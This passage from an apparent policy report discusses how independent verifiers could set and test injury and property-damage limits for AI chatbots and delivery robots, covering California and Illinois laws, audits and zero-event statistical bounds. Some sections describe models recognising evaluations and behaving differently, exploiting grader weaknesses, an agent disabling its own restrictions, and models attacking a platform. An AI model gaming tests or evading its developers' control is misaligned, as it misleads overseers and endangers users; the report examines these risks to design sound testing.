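The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it made. It must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) doesn't define that phrase. Hanson knows of no method that is scalable and highly accurate outside a clinic.

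The number of referrals is a poor metric on its own. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis, and one refers 9,000 of them while the other refers 4,000. The report contains only the number of referrals, so a reader might conclude that the second chatbot's users were in better health. An IVO would also need the number of users in crisis, or at least an estimate of it from a sample of conversations.

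An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law doesn't. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires audits of chatbots that children can use. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its requirements begin on 1 July 2027. It is the only American law that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

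Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. These risks include reasonably foreseeable physical harm, so the law covers injuries. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, operators must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

The chatbot law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The auditor reports whether the operator has established suitable policies and followed them, and signs the report under penalty of perjury. The legislative summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier drafts of the bill came closer to setting such a level. Some required operators to assess how likely each harm was, and one required them to ensure that the chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. The summary of the enacted law contains neither requirement.

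The table scores all five candidates against Virginia's four-part test, for injury and property damage only.

| Candidate | Acceptable risk | Metrics | Targets and methods | Continuing evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 frameworks | Developer decides, for catastrophes only | Developer decides | Developer decides | Partial: yearly review of the framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer decides, and the AI Office can object | Partial | Developer decides | Yes |
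| AILuminate | Missing | Yes: share of replies that break the rules | Partial: grades relative to other models | Missing: each result covers one version |
| AIUC-1 | Company decides | Partial | Partial: test methods without an injury limit | Yes: repeated outside tests |
| SB 243 and Adam's Law | Missing | Partial: number of referrals | Missing | Partial: yearly reports, and audits for children's use |

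AILuminate and AIUC-1 are the most useful starting points because both produce results for individual products. An IVO could take a metric from AILuminate and a testing schedule from AIUC-1, but it would still have to decide how many failures to allow.

### The casualty and dollar thresholds for catastrophe

The laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) contain numbers for death, injury and property damage that some readers might be tempted to use as limits.

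| Law or proposal | Deaths and injuries | Property damage | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | At least 100 killed or at least 500 seriously injured | At least $1 billion | One event or any 12 months |

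New York's amended RAISE Act uses much the same definitions as the California and Illinois laws, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The third row comes from Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which proposes making developers liable for catastrophes even if they weren't careless. The proposal also counts significant disruption of critical infrastructure as a catastrophe.

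In California and Illinois, the damage must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Both laws exclude the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere.

These thresholds define how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe under the laws. An acceptable level of risk also needs a frequency, such as one injury per 10 million hours, but the laws refer only to a "foreseeable and material risk" and set no frequency, even for catastrophes. Treating every event below the thresholds as acceptable would also be absurd, because that would include a boiler explosion that killed 40 tenants.

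Chatbots are most likely to hurt large numbers of people through many separate conversations, and a threshold that counts one incident at a time misses this harm. If a chatbot with 100 million users contributed to one death per million users each year, 100 people would die annually, but California's threshold would never apply because each death would be a separate incident. The model bill's 12-month count could reach 100, although someone would have to prove that the chatbot caused each death.

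SB 53's reporting rules do cover smaller harms. If loss of control of a model kills or injures even one person, the developer must report it, normally within 15 days. This might cover an agent that disabled its own restrictions and then scalded somebody, but probably not one that stayed within its instructions and scalded somebody by choosing the wrong temperature.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and proposals in Congress

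Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The annual audits begin in 2028. The details below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the signed law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

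Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report covers the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

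The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms. The comparison is helpful for understanding the auditors' independence but misleading about the benchmark they use. An accountant checks a company's books against rules that other people wrote, but an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with a law that lets the developer write its own thresholds. Because of this, two developers with very different tolerance for risk could both get clean reports.

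Independent evaluation can also be expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator that needs gifts of this size depends on the developer's goodwill, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. A state that requires audits should also require developers to supply the computing power.

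No comparable proposal in Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main ones: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

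None of the three would override stronger state laws. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to ordinary injuries because it concerns harm to third parties, such as a scalded tenant.

Some developers also want compulsory testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Anthropic proposed that evaluators publish their own view of a developer's risk report, including any disagreements with it. This approach is better suited than the Illinois report to finding weak thresholds. But Amodei's four areas don't include bad advice to users, so an evaluator could complete the program without testing any conversations about self-harm.

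### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

Someone has to judge which chatbot replies are bad, and people disagree about this more than about whether a robot stopped. In 2025, clinicians whom OpenAI asked to grade replies to users in distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Requiring that 99% of replies be "appropriate" makes little sense when graders disagree this often. They should agree much more often on narrower questions, such as whether a reply described a method of self-harm or gave a crisis number.

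Using models as graders is cheaper but introduces its own errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful replies could raise the share a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. Some graders missed every reply designed to fool them. A chatbot's developer could unintentionally exploit this weakness, because training a model to score well with a particular grader may teach it whatever style that grader scores highly.

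A model can also do well on a test because its training data included it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) examined a popular set of programming problems. Models given only the description of a bug named the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time, but no more than 53% of the time for projects outside the test set. Some of the difference probably comes from memorization. The study was about code, but a developer's training data could just as easily include published prompts about self-harm. The verifier should therefore keep its prompts secret, like the test scans for the stroke software.

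Models that recognize a test are harder to deal with. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at it.

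Recognizing a test is a problem only if the system then behaves differently. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A chatbot could learn similar behavior without anyone programming it, since training could reward caution mainly in conversations that look like tests.

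A model can also answer questions about danger well and still act unsafely, as GPT-6 Luna's results in the simulated household tests showed. The boiler agent therefore needs a test in which it can send commands, preferably to a simulated boiler that it can't easily tell from the real one.

The best check on all these problems is to compare test results with real use. If a chatbot fails 1% of the test conversations about self-harm but reviewers find failures in 4% of a random sample of real ones, the IVO should use the 4% figure. This comparison requires the company to keep some of the most private conversations people have and show them to outsiders. Hanson warns that state laws on health data restrict this, even when the company has only inferred that somebody is unwell. An IVO could review conversations on the company's premises with names removed, though a distressed person's story can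 still identify them.

### What imperfect tests can still show

Defenders of current tests are right that the tests expose large differences between models. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. For the questions that clinicians considered high-risk, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. A direct answer isn't always harmful, and companies have since replaced all of these models. But disagreement between graders couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 58 percentage points.

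Suppose a grader misjudges one in ten good replies and one in ten bad ones.

| True share of bad replies | Share the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 40% | 42% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 10.8% |

The grader easily distinguishes the model with 40% bad replies from the one with 5%. It can barely distinguish 2% from 1%, although a model with a 2% rate gives twice as many people a bad reply. An IVO can therefore use an imperfect test to reject the worst systems, but needs a much more accurate one to certify that failures are rare. The case for imperfect tests is also weaker when models recognize tests, because the model that is best at spotting a test could score highest.

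Governments have begun to agree on how to run these tests. In February 2026, a ten-member network of government bodies, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST calls the consensus preliminary and says it draws partly on NIST's own draft guidance on automated testing. The agreed practices cover how to measure what models can do. An IVO can write them into its test method, which should make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but the practices don't set a limit on how many bad replies a chatbot may give to people in crisis.

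## Writing a testable criterion for physical harm

Most AI benchmarks set no maximum injury rate, so an IVO will often have to set its own. It can use roughly the same procedure for any system. The main example here is a hypothetical fleet of 200 delivery robots that each run ten hours a day.

### Seven steps to a pass mark

1. **Name the harm and who bears it.** An injury counts if somebody gets medical treatment for it within seven days. It counts whether that person was walking, cycling or sitting on a bus that braked for a robot.
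2. **Fix the operating conditions.** The robots use sidewalks and signal-controlled crossings in one city, by day and night, at up to 6 km/h. They stay in the depot when there is ice.
3. **Choose the acceptable level.** The fleet may cause at most one injury per 100,000 hours.
4. **Pick a metric.** The IVO counts injuries per hour of travel. If it also counted hours spent parked outside restaurants, the operator could improve its rate by making the robots wait longer.
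5. **Set the confidence required.** At 95% confidence, a fleet whose true injury rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing.
6. **Specify the evidence.** The IVO uses the robots' logs, insurance claims, police and hospital reports, and calls to a phone number printed on each robot.
7. **Say what happens on failure.** A fleet that fails goes back to supervised testing. The certificate also states the monthly number of injuries at which the IVO suspends it.

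The order matters because an IVO that starts with the metric will probably choose something the robots already record, such as emergency stops, even if it has little to do with injuries. As with medical devices, the acceptable level also has to be set before the results are known. Otherwise a company that injured one person in 60,000 hours will find reasons to set the limit at one in 50,000 hours.

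These robots run for a combined 2,000 hours a day, so at the limit they would injure somebody every 50 days. A city council can judge that much more easily than a rate per 100,000 hours.

### Four ways to choose the acceptable level

| Method | What it would mean for the robots | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rate | At most one injury per 100,000 hours | Somebody has to justify the number |
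| Parity with a competent human | No more injuries per delivery than a careful courier causes | Nobody keeps separate records for careful couriers |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Every precaution whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to its benefit | It gives a tester no number |
| Benefit against risk | The robots prevent more injuries than they cause | The people who benefit may not be the ones who get hurt |

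An absolute rate is the easiest criterion to verify. A regulator can give reasons for the rate it chooses, even though the number can look arbitrary. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, bases its numerical targets on arguments made at public inquiries and on government policy statements. The targets aren't legal limits, and a plant's operator may use a different approach, but ONR's assessors still check the plant against the targets or an equivalent.

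A safety criterion based on human performance has to specify which human. The Department for Transport describes three versions that Britain's law-reform commissions considered for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied to the consultation wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

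Whether robots are safer than couriers can also depend on the unit of comparison. Suppose couriers injure one person per 60,000 hours and the robots' limit is one per 100,000 hours. If a courier makes three deliveries an hour and a robot makes one, couriers injure one person per 180,000 deliveries, while robots at their limit injure one per 100,000. The robots would be safer per hour but more dangerous per delivery. Deliveries are the fairer basis because customers want a certain number of meals, not hours of work.

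The usual test in British safety law is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable." The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of that law, explains that a company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose better night cameras for the fleet cost $300,000 and would prevent two injuries, which the IVO values at $100,000 each. The cost is one and a half times the benefit, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the operator should buy the cameras. HSE does not consider whether the operator can afford them.

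HSE has no formula for how much is "gross". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document about major chemical sites, mentions a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit, with the ratio of cost to benefit rising as the risk rises. Two assessors could easily disagree about the cameras, so this method works poorly as a pass/fail test. It is still useful alongside a fixed limit, because the operator of a fleet that comfortably meets the limit would otherwise have no reason to fix a fault, even if the repair was cheap.

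Weighing benefit against risk works best when the same person gets both. For example, software that reorders scans may help or harm the same stroke patient. But a pedestrian who trips over a delivery robot gets no benefit from the delivery. Fewer moped accidents would be a benefit, but mostly to the couriers who no longer ride mopeds.

A sensible criterion would use an absolute rate of physical harm as the pass mark, justify that rate partly by comparison with humans, and also require any cheap precautions.

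Neither the company nor an IVO that wants its business should choose the numerical limit alone. Under the Virginia General Assembly's original bill, a state agency would have approved each IVO's proposal with advice from a council of up to 12 people, none of whom could work for an AI developer or deployer. In Britain, the transport secretary sets the standard for automated vehicles, and the courts ultimately decide what is reasonably practicable. The body that can ban delivery robots from the sidewalk should approve the limit for them, because pedestrians have no practical way to refuse the risk themselves.

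### The zero-event bound

The next problem is how much injury-free operation it takes to show that the fleet meets its limit. Let p be the true chance of harm in one trial, which could be an hour of travel, a crossing or a conversation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a clean record has a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20.

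(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. With 1,000 trials, the approximation gives 0.003 and the exact answer is 0.00299. NASA (2023) uses an equivalent formula for electronic parts, dividing −ln α by the total hours on test, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. After 1,000 harmless trials, the true rate could be zero or close to 3 in 1,000, and the trials alone can't show which. The 95% confidence level also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the fleet meets the limit. That probability would depend on what was already known about the robots, as well as on the test.

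### How long the robot fleet has to run

To show a rate below one injury per 100,000 hours, the fleet must run for about 300,000 combined hours without an injury, which takes 150 days at 2,000 hours a day. Under NIST's handbook of engineering statistics, testers can pool hours across robots, so 200 robots running for 1,500 hours each count the same as one robot running for 300,000.

If the test allows one injury, the handbook's multiplier rises from 3.00 to 4.74, and the fleet needs about 474,000 hours. The table's last column shows how often a good fleet, one that injures somebody once in 300,000 hours, would pass.

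| Injuries allowed | Hours needed | Days for 200 robots | Chance that the good fleet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 150 | 37% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 237 | 53% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 315 | 65% |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 526 | 86% |

A fleet three times as safe as the limit would therefore fail the shortest test nearly two times out of three. Longer tests are fairer to safe operators, but they expose the public to an unproven fleet for longer.

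The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. Otherwise it could aim for zero injuries, extend the test after the first injury, and extend it again after the second. A fleet exactly at the limit would then have about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Requiring less confidence makes the test much shorter. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, notes that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. At that level, our fleet would need only 69,000 injury-free hours, or 35 days, but a fleet exactly at the limit would pass half the time. American military programs often use a "three times rule", according to STAT T&E COE (2013), a military testing centre. Under this rule, a drone that must average 100 hours between failures is tested for 300 hours and may fail once, which gives 80% confidence. Even a drone that averages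 200 hours between failures would fail this test about 44% of the time.

All these figures assume that the injury rate stays constant. A 150-day test from April to September includes no winter darkness, so the certificate should either exclude winter or wait until the robots have been tested in it. The figures also assume that injuries are independent. If a faulty update makes every robot misread signals on the same afternoon, 200 robots provide much less evidence than 200 separate trials.

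Strictly speaking, the count should restart if the operator changes the software after an injury. An IVO could keep some of the earlier hours if the operator's change plan covers the correction, but it should have to explain why those hours still apply.

### A separate criterion for property damage

Property damage needs its own criterion, because no sensible total can combine broken mirrors with broken legs. One possible version is:

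*The robots cause at most one incident per 20,000 hours in which repairing or replacing other people's property costs $500 or more.*

Without a cost threshold, the result would depend on whether people report scratches. The criterion should also specify who estimates the cost and which year's prices apply, and it should exclude damage to the robot and its cargo. If many repairs cost just under $500, the IVO should check the invoices.

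The IVO can check this criterion during the same 300,000 hours. A fleet exactly at the limit would average 15 incidents over that period. By NIST's multipliers, the tested fleet passes at 95% confidence if it has eight or fewer incidents.

In a count of incidents, a broken $600 mirror counts the same as a $2 million apartment fire, so severe damage needs a separate rule. The IVO could suspend the certificate after any incident that costs more than $50,000. Fires are too rare for the IVO to wait for fleet statistics on them, so it should also require the ordinary electrical tests for the battery and charger.

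### The same bound for a chatbot

A medicine chatbot can answer 3,000 test prompts in minutes. The IVO might define a dangerous answer as one that recommends more than the maximum dose on the medicine's label. If the chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 representative prompts, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

At a million such conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. If one in 50 people who get such an answer takes the dose, as in the earlier example, that could mean 20 poisonings a day. The real number might be zero, but the test can't rule out 20.

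The requirement that prompts be representative is also hard to meet, because real users misspell the names of medicines, leave out the patient's age and ask follow-up questions. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions each worded ten ways, and the chatbot treats every wording of a question alike, there are only 300 independent trials and the limit is 1 in 100.

Somebody also has to judge the answers. Showing that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in a million would take three million prompts without a dangerous answer. At a minute per answer, checking them would take a pharmacist about 25 years of full-time work. A model can grade much faster, but if it misses one dangerous answer in five, a test of 3,000 prompts in which it finds none supports an upper limit of only 1 in 800.

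### Why testing alone can't support very strong claims

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

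Real fleets will eventually kill someone, and the public would like them to be safer than human drivers. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles required for an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they are much easier to test. The fleet could show parity with human drivers on reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

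Waymo's fleet is now much larger than the hundred cars Kalra and Paddock assumed, but it drove most of its miles after it began carrying passengers. Their main conclusion, that test driving can't prove a low death rate before release, still holds.

They also point out that the human benchmark changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A criterion based on parity with humans should therefore state the year of the human data and when the IVO will update it.

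Testing takes much longer for software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

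Developers fix faults as they find them, but rapid early improvement is poor evidence that a system has become extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in data from an earlier experiment, where one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

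Butler and Finelli identify an exception. Very high reliability becomes measurable if a system rarely gets new inputs but a computer can test it quickly. With one input a day in use and ten tests a second, testing would take an expected 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. Some AI systems partly fit this description, such as software that reads a few scans a day. A popular chatbot can also be tested quickly, but it gets millions of inputs a day. Testing can therefore measure the risk to each user long before it can show that the total number of bad answers is acceptable. In both cases, the tester still needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad.

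In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software researcher Bev Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Testing the warehouse truck against its target of five dangerous failures in 10 million hours would take 6 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is feasible for a large fleet already in use but not for a prototype.

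### Partial substitutes for injury counts

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a test can record enough of them in less time. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied to Kalra and Paddock that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. By his reading of their graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough.

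This assumes that a crash stays as likely to kill as before. If a driverless fleet crashes half as often, but each crash is three times as likely to kill someone, its crash record improves while deaths rise by half. Seat belts also don't protect pedestrians. An IVO that counts near misses should keep counting injuries too, and recalculate the ratio between the two as data come in.

**Simulation.** A computer can simulate 300,000 robot hours in a few days, including situations too dangerous to stage. The results apply to the real robot only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes it fail. If none of the simulated traffic lights has an illuminated advertisement behind it, the robot might have a perfect record in simulation and still roll onto a real crossing against a red light.

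The IVO can test the simulator by having it predict what the robot will do at 200 real crossings. Even if all 200 predictions are correct, the simulator's error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the same 3/n rule, which is far too high for simulation alone to support a claim of one failure in a million.

Stress tests can show that a rare condition causes few failures, using far fewer trials than ordinary testing. Suppose a confusing advertisement appears at one crossing in 1,000. If the robot waits correctly in 3,000 trials with such an advertisement, its failure rate in that condition is below 1 in 1,000, so the condition contributes at most one failure per million ordinary crossings. Showing this without the stress test would take about 3 million ordinary crossings.

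The saving depends on knowing how common the condition is. If the city allows ten times as many advertisements, the contribution rises tenfold. The saving also depends on having found all the dangerous conditions, because 3,000 successes at night do not show how the system performs in low winter sun.

Testers sometimes make a condition more extreme than it would be in use and then extrapolate the results to normal conditions. NIST warns that two statistical models can fit the test data equally well but predict failure rates in normal conditions that differ by orders of magnitude. It is safer to test rare conditions at the severity robots will meet in use.

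If an operator already has a record for an earlier model of robot, a tester using NIST's Bayesian method adds that model's failures and hours to the new model's. For example, if the earlier model injured one person in 200,000 hours, the new model would need only about 100,000 injury-free hours, or 50 days, instead of 300,000.

This assumes that the new model is about as safe as the old one. If a cheaper camera has made it twice as dangerous as the limit allows, it has a 14% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with 0.2% for the full one. Oddly, if the IVO distrusts the old record and counts it at half weight, the new test gets slightly shorter, at about 92,000 hours, because the old injury also counts for half.

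A post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, makes the general point that confidence in a vehicle's safety after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand. The IVO should therefore publish the prior evidence it accepted and show what the result would have been without it.

In a staged release, the operator starts with 20 robots and adds more if they do well. This limits the harm if the robots turn out to be dangerous. At ten times the permitted injury rate, 20 robots would injure about three people in 150 days, while 200 would injure about 30.

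Twenty robots also produce only a tenth of the evidence, so an injury-free trial of 150 days shows only that the rate is below one injury in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the limit. Staged release assumes that later stages will resemble earlier ones. The pilot results will be misleading if the pilot takes place in a quiet suburb, with an employee walking behind each robot, and the full fleet then operates downtown unaccompanied.

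Kalra and Paddock still think pilots are probably essential, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also want regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence accumulates. For the robots, the IVO could issue a provisional certificate for 20 machines and state what results would allow 50, then 200. This is probably the best of the five substitutes, because it is the only one that leads to the evidence the IVO wants.

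### Common drafting faults

The most common fault is an undefined word, such as "appropriate", "robust", "regularly" or "minimize". "Reasonably practicable" is also vague, but it works in Britain because courts have interpreted it since at least 1949 and inspectors can compare a company's conduct with documented good practice. A new AI standard has no such rulings or documented practice to rely on, so its drafters should replace each vague word with a number, a named test or a named person who decides.

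An average injury rate can hide a higher risk to a vulnerable group. Suppose the robots spend 95% of their hours downtown, where they injure one person per 200,000 hours, and 5% near a care home, where they injure one per 10,000. The average is one per 103,000 hours, so the fleet meets its limit even though its injury rate near the care home is 20 times the rate downtown.

HSE avoids this by assessing the risk to hypothetical people, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to a major hazard. An IVO could likewise set a separate limit for the streets near the care home, but the fleet travels there for only 100 hours a day, so accumulating 300,000 hours would take eight years. A stress test is more practical. If a robot gives way to a slow-moving dummy with a walking frame in each of 300 trials, its failure rate in that situation is below 1 in 100.

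Targets can also reward under-reporting. If an operator misses one injury in four, a fleet that injures one person per 75,000 hours will report one per 100,000. That rate of under-reporting is plausible, since Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that about a quarter of road injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The IVO should therefore count injuries from several sources, require recorders whose data the operator can't edit, and treat a missing log as a failure. It should be careful about penalizing near misses that employees report voluntarily, because employees will stop reporting them.

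A typical vague requirement reads:

*The operator shall take appropriate measures to ensure that its robots operate safely around pedestrians.*

A testable version might read:

*On sidewalks and signal-controlled crossings in the city, at up to 6 km/h and without ice, the robots cause at most one injury per 100,000 hours of travel, at 95% confidence. An injury is any physical harm for which a person gets medical treatment within seven days, including a person in a vehicle that brakes or swerves for a robot. The IVO counts injuries from robot logs, insurance claims, police and hospital reports, and calls from the public. Before the test, the operator chooses to allow either no injuries in 300,000 hours or two in 630,000. The robot must also give way to a slow-moving dummy with a walking frame in 300 trials out of 300. If the fleet fails, or a log is missing, the operator returns to supervised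 testing.*

An operator could still dispute whether a robot caused a particular sprained wrist, so the criterion also needs to name the person who decides.
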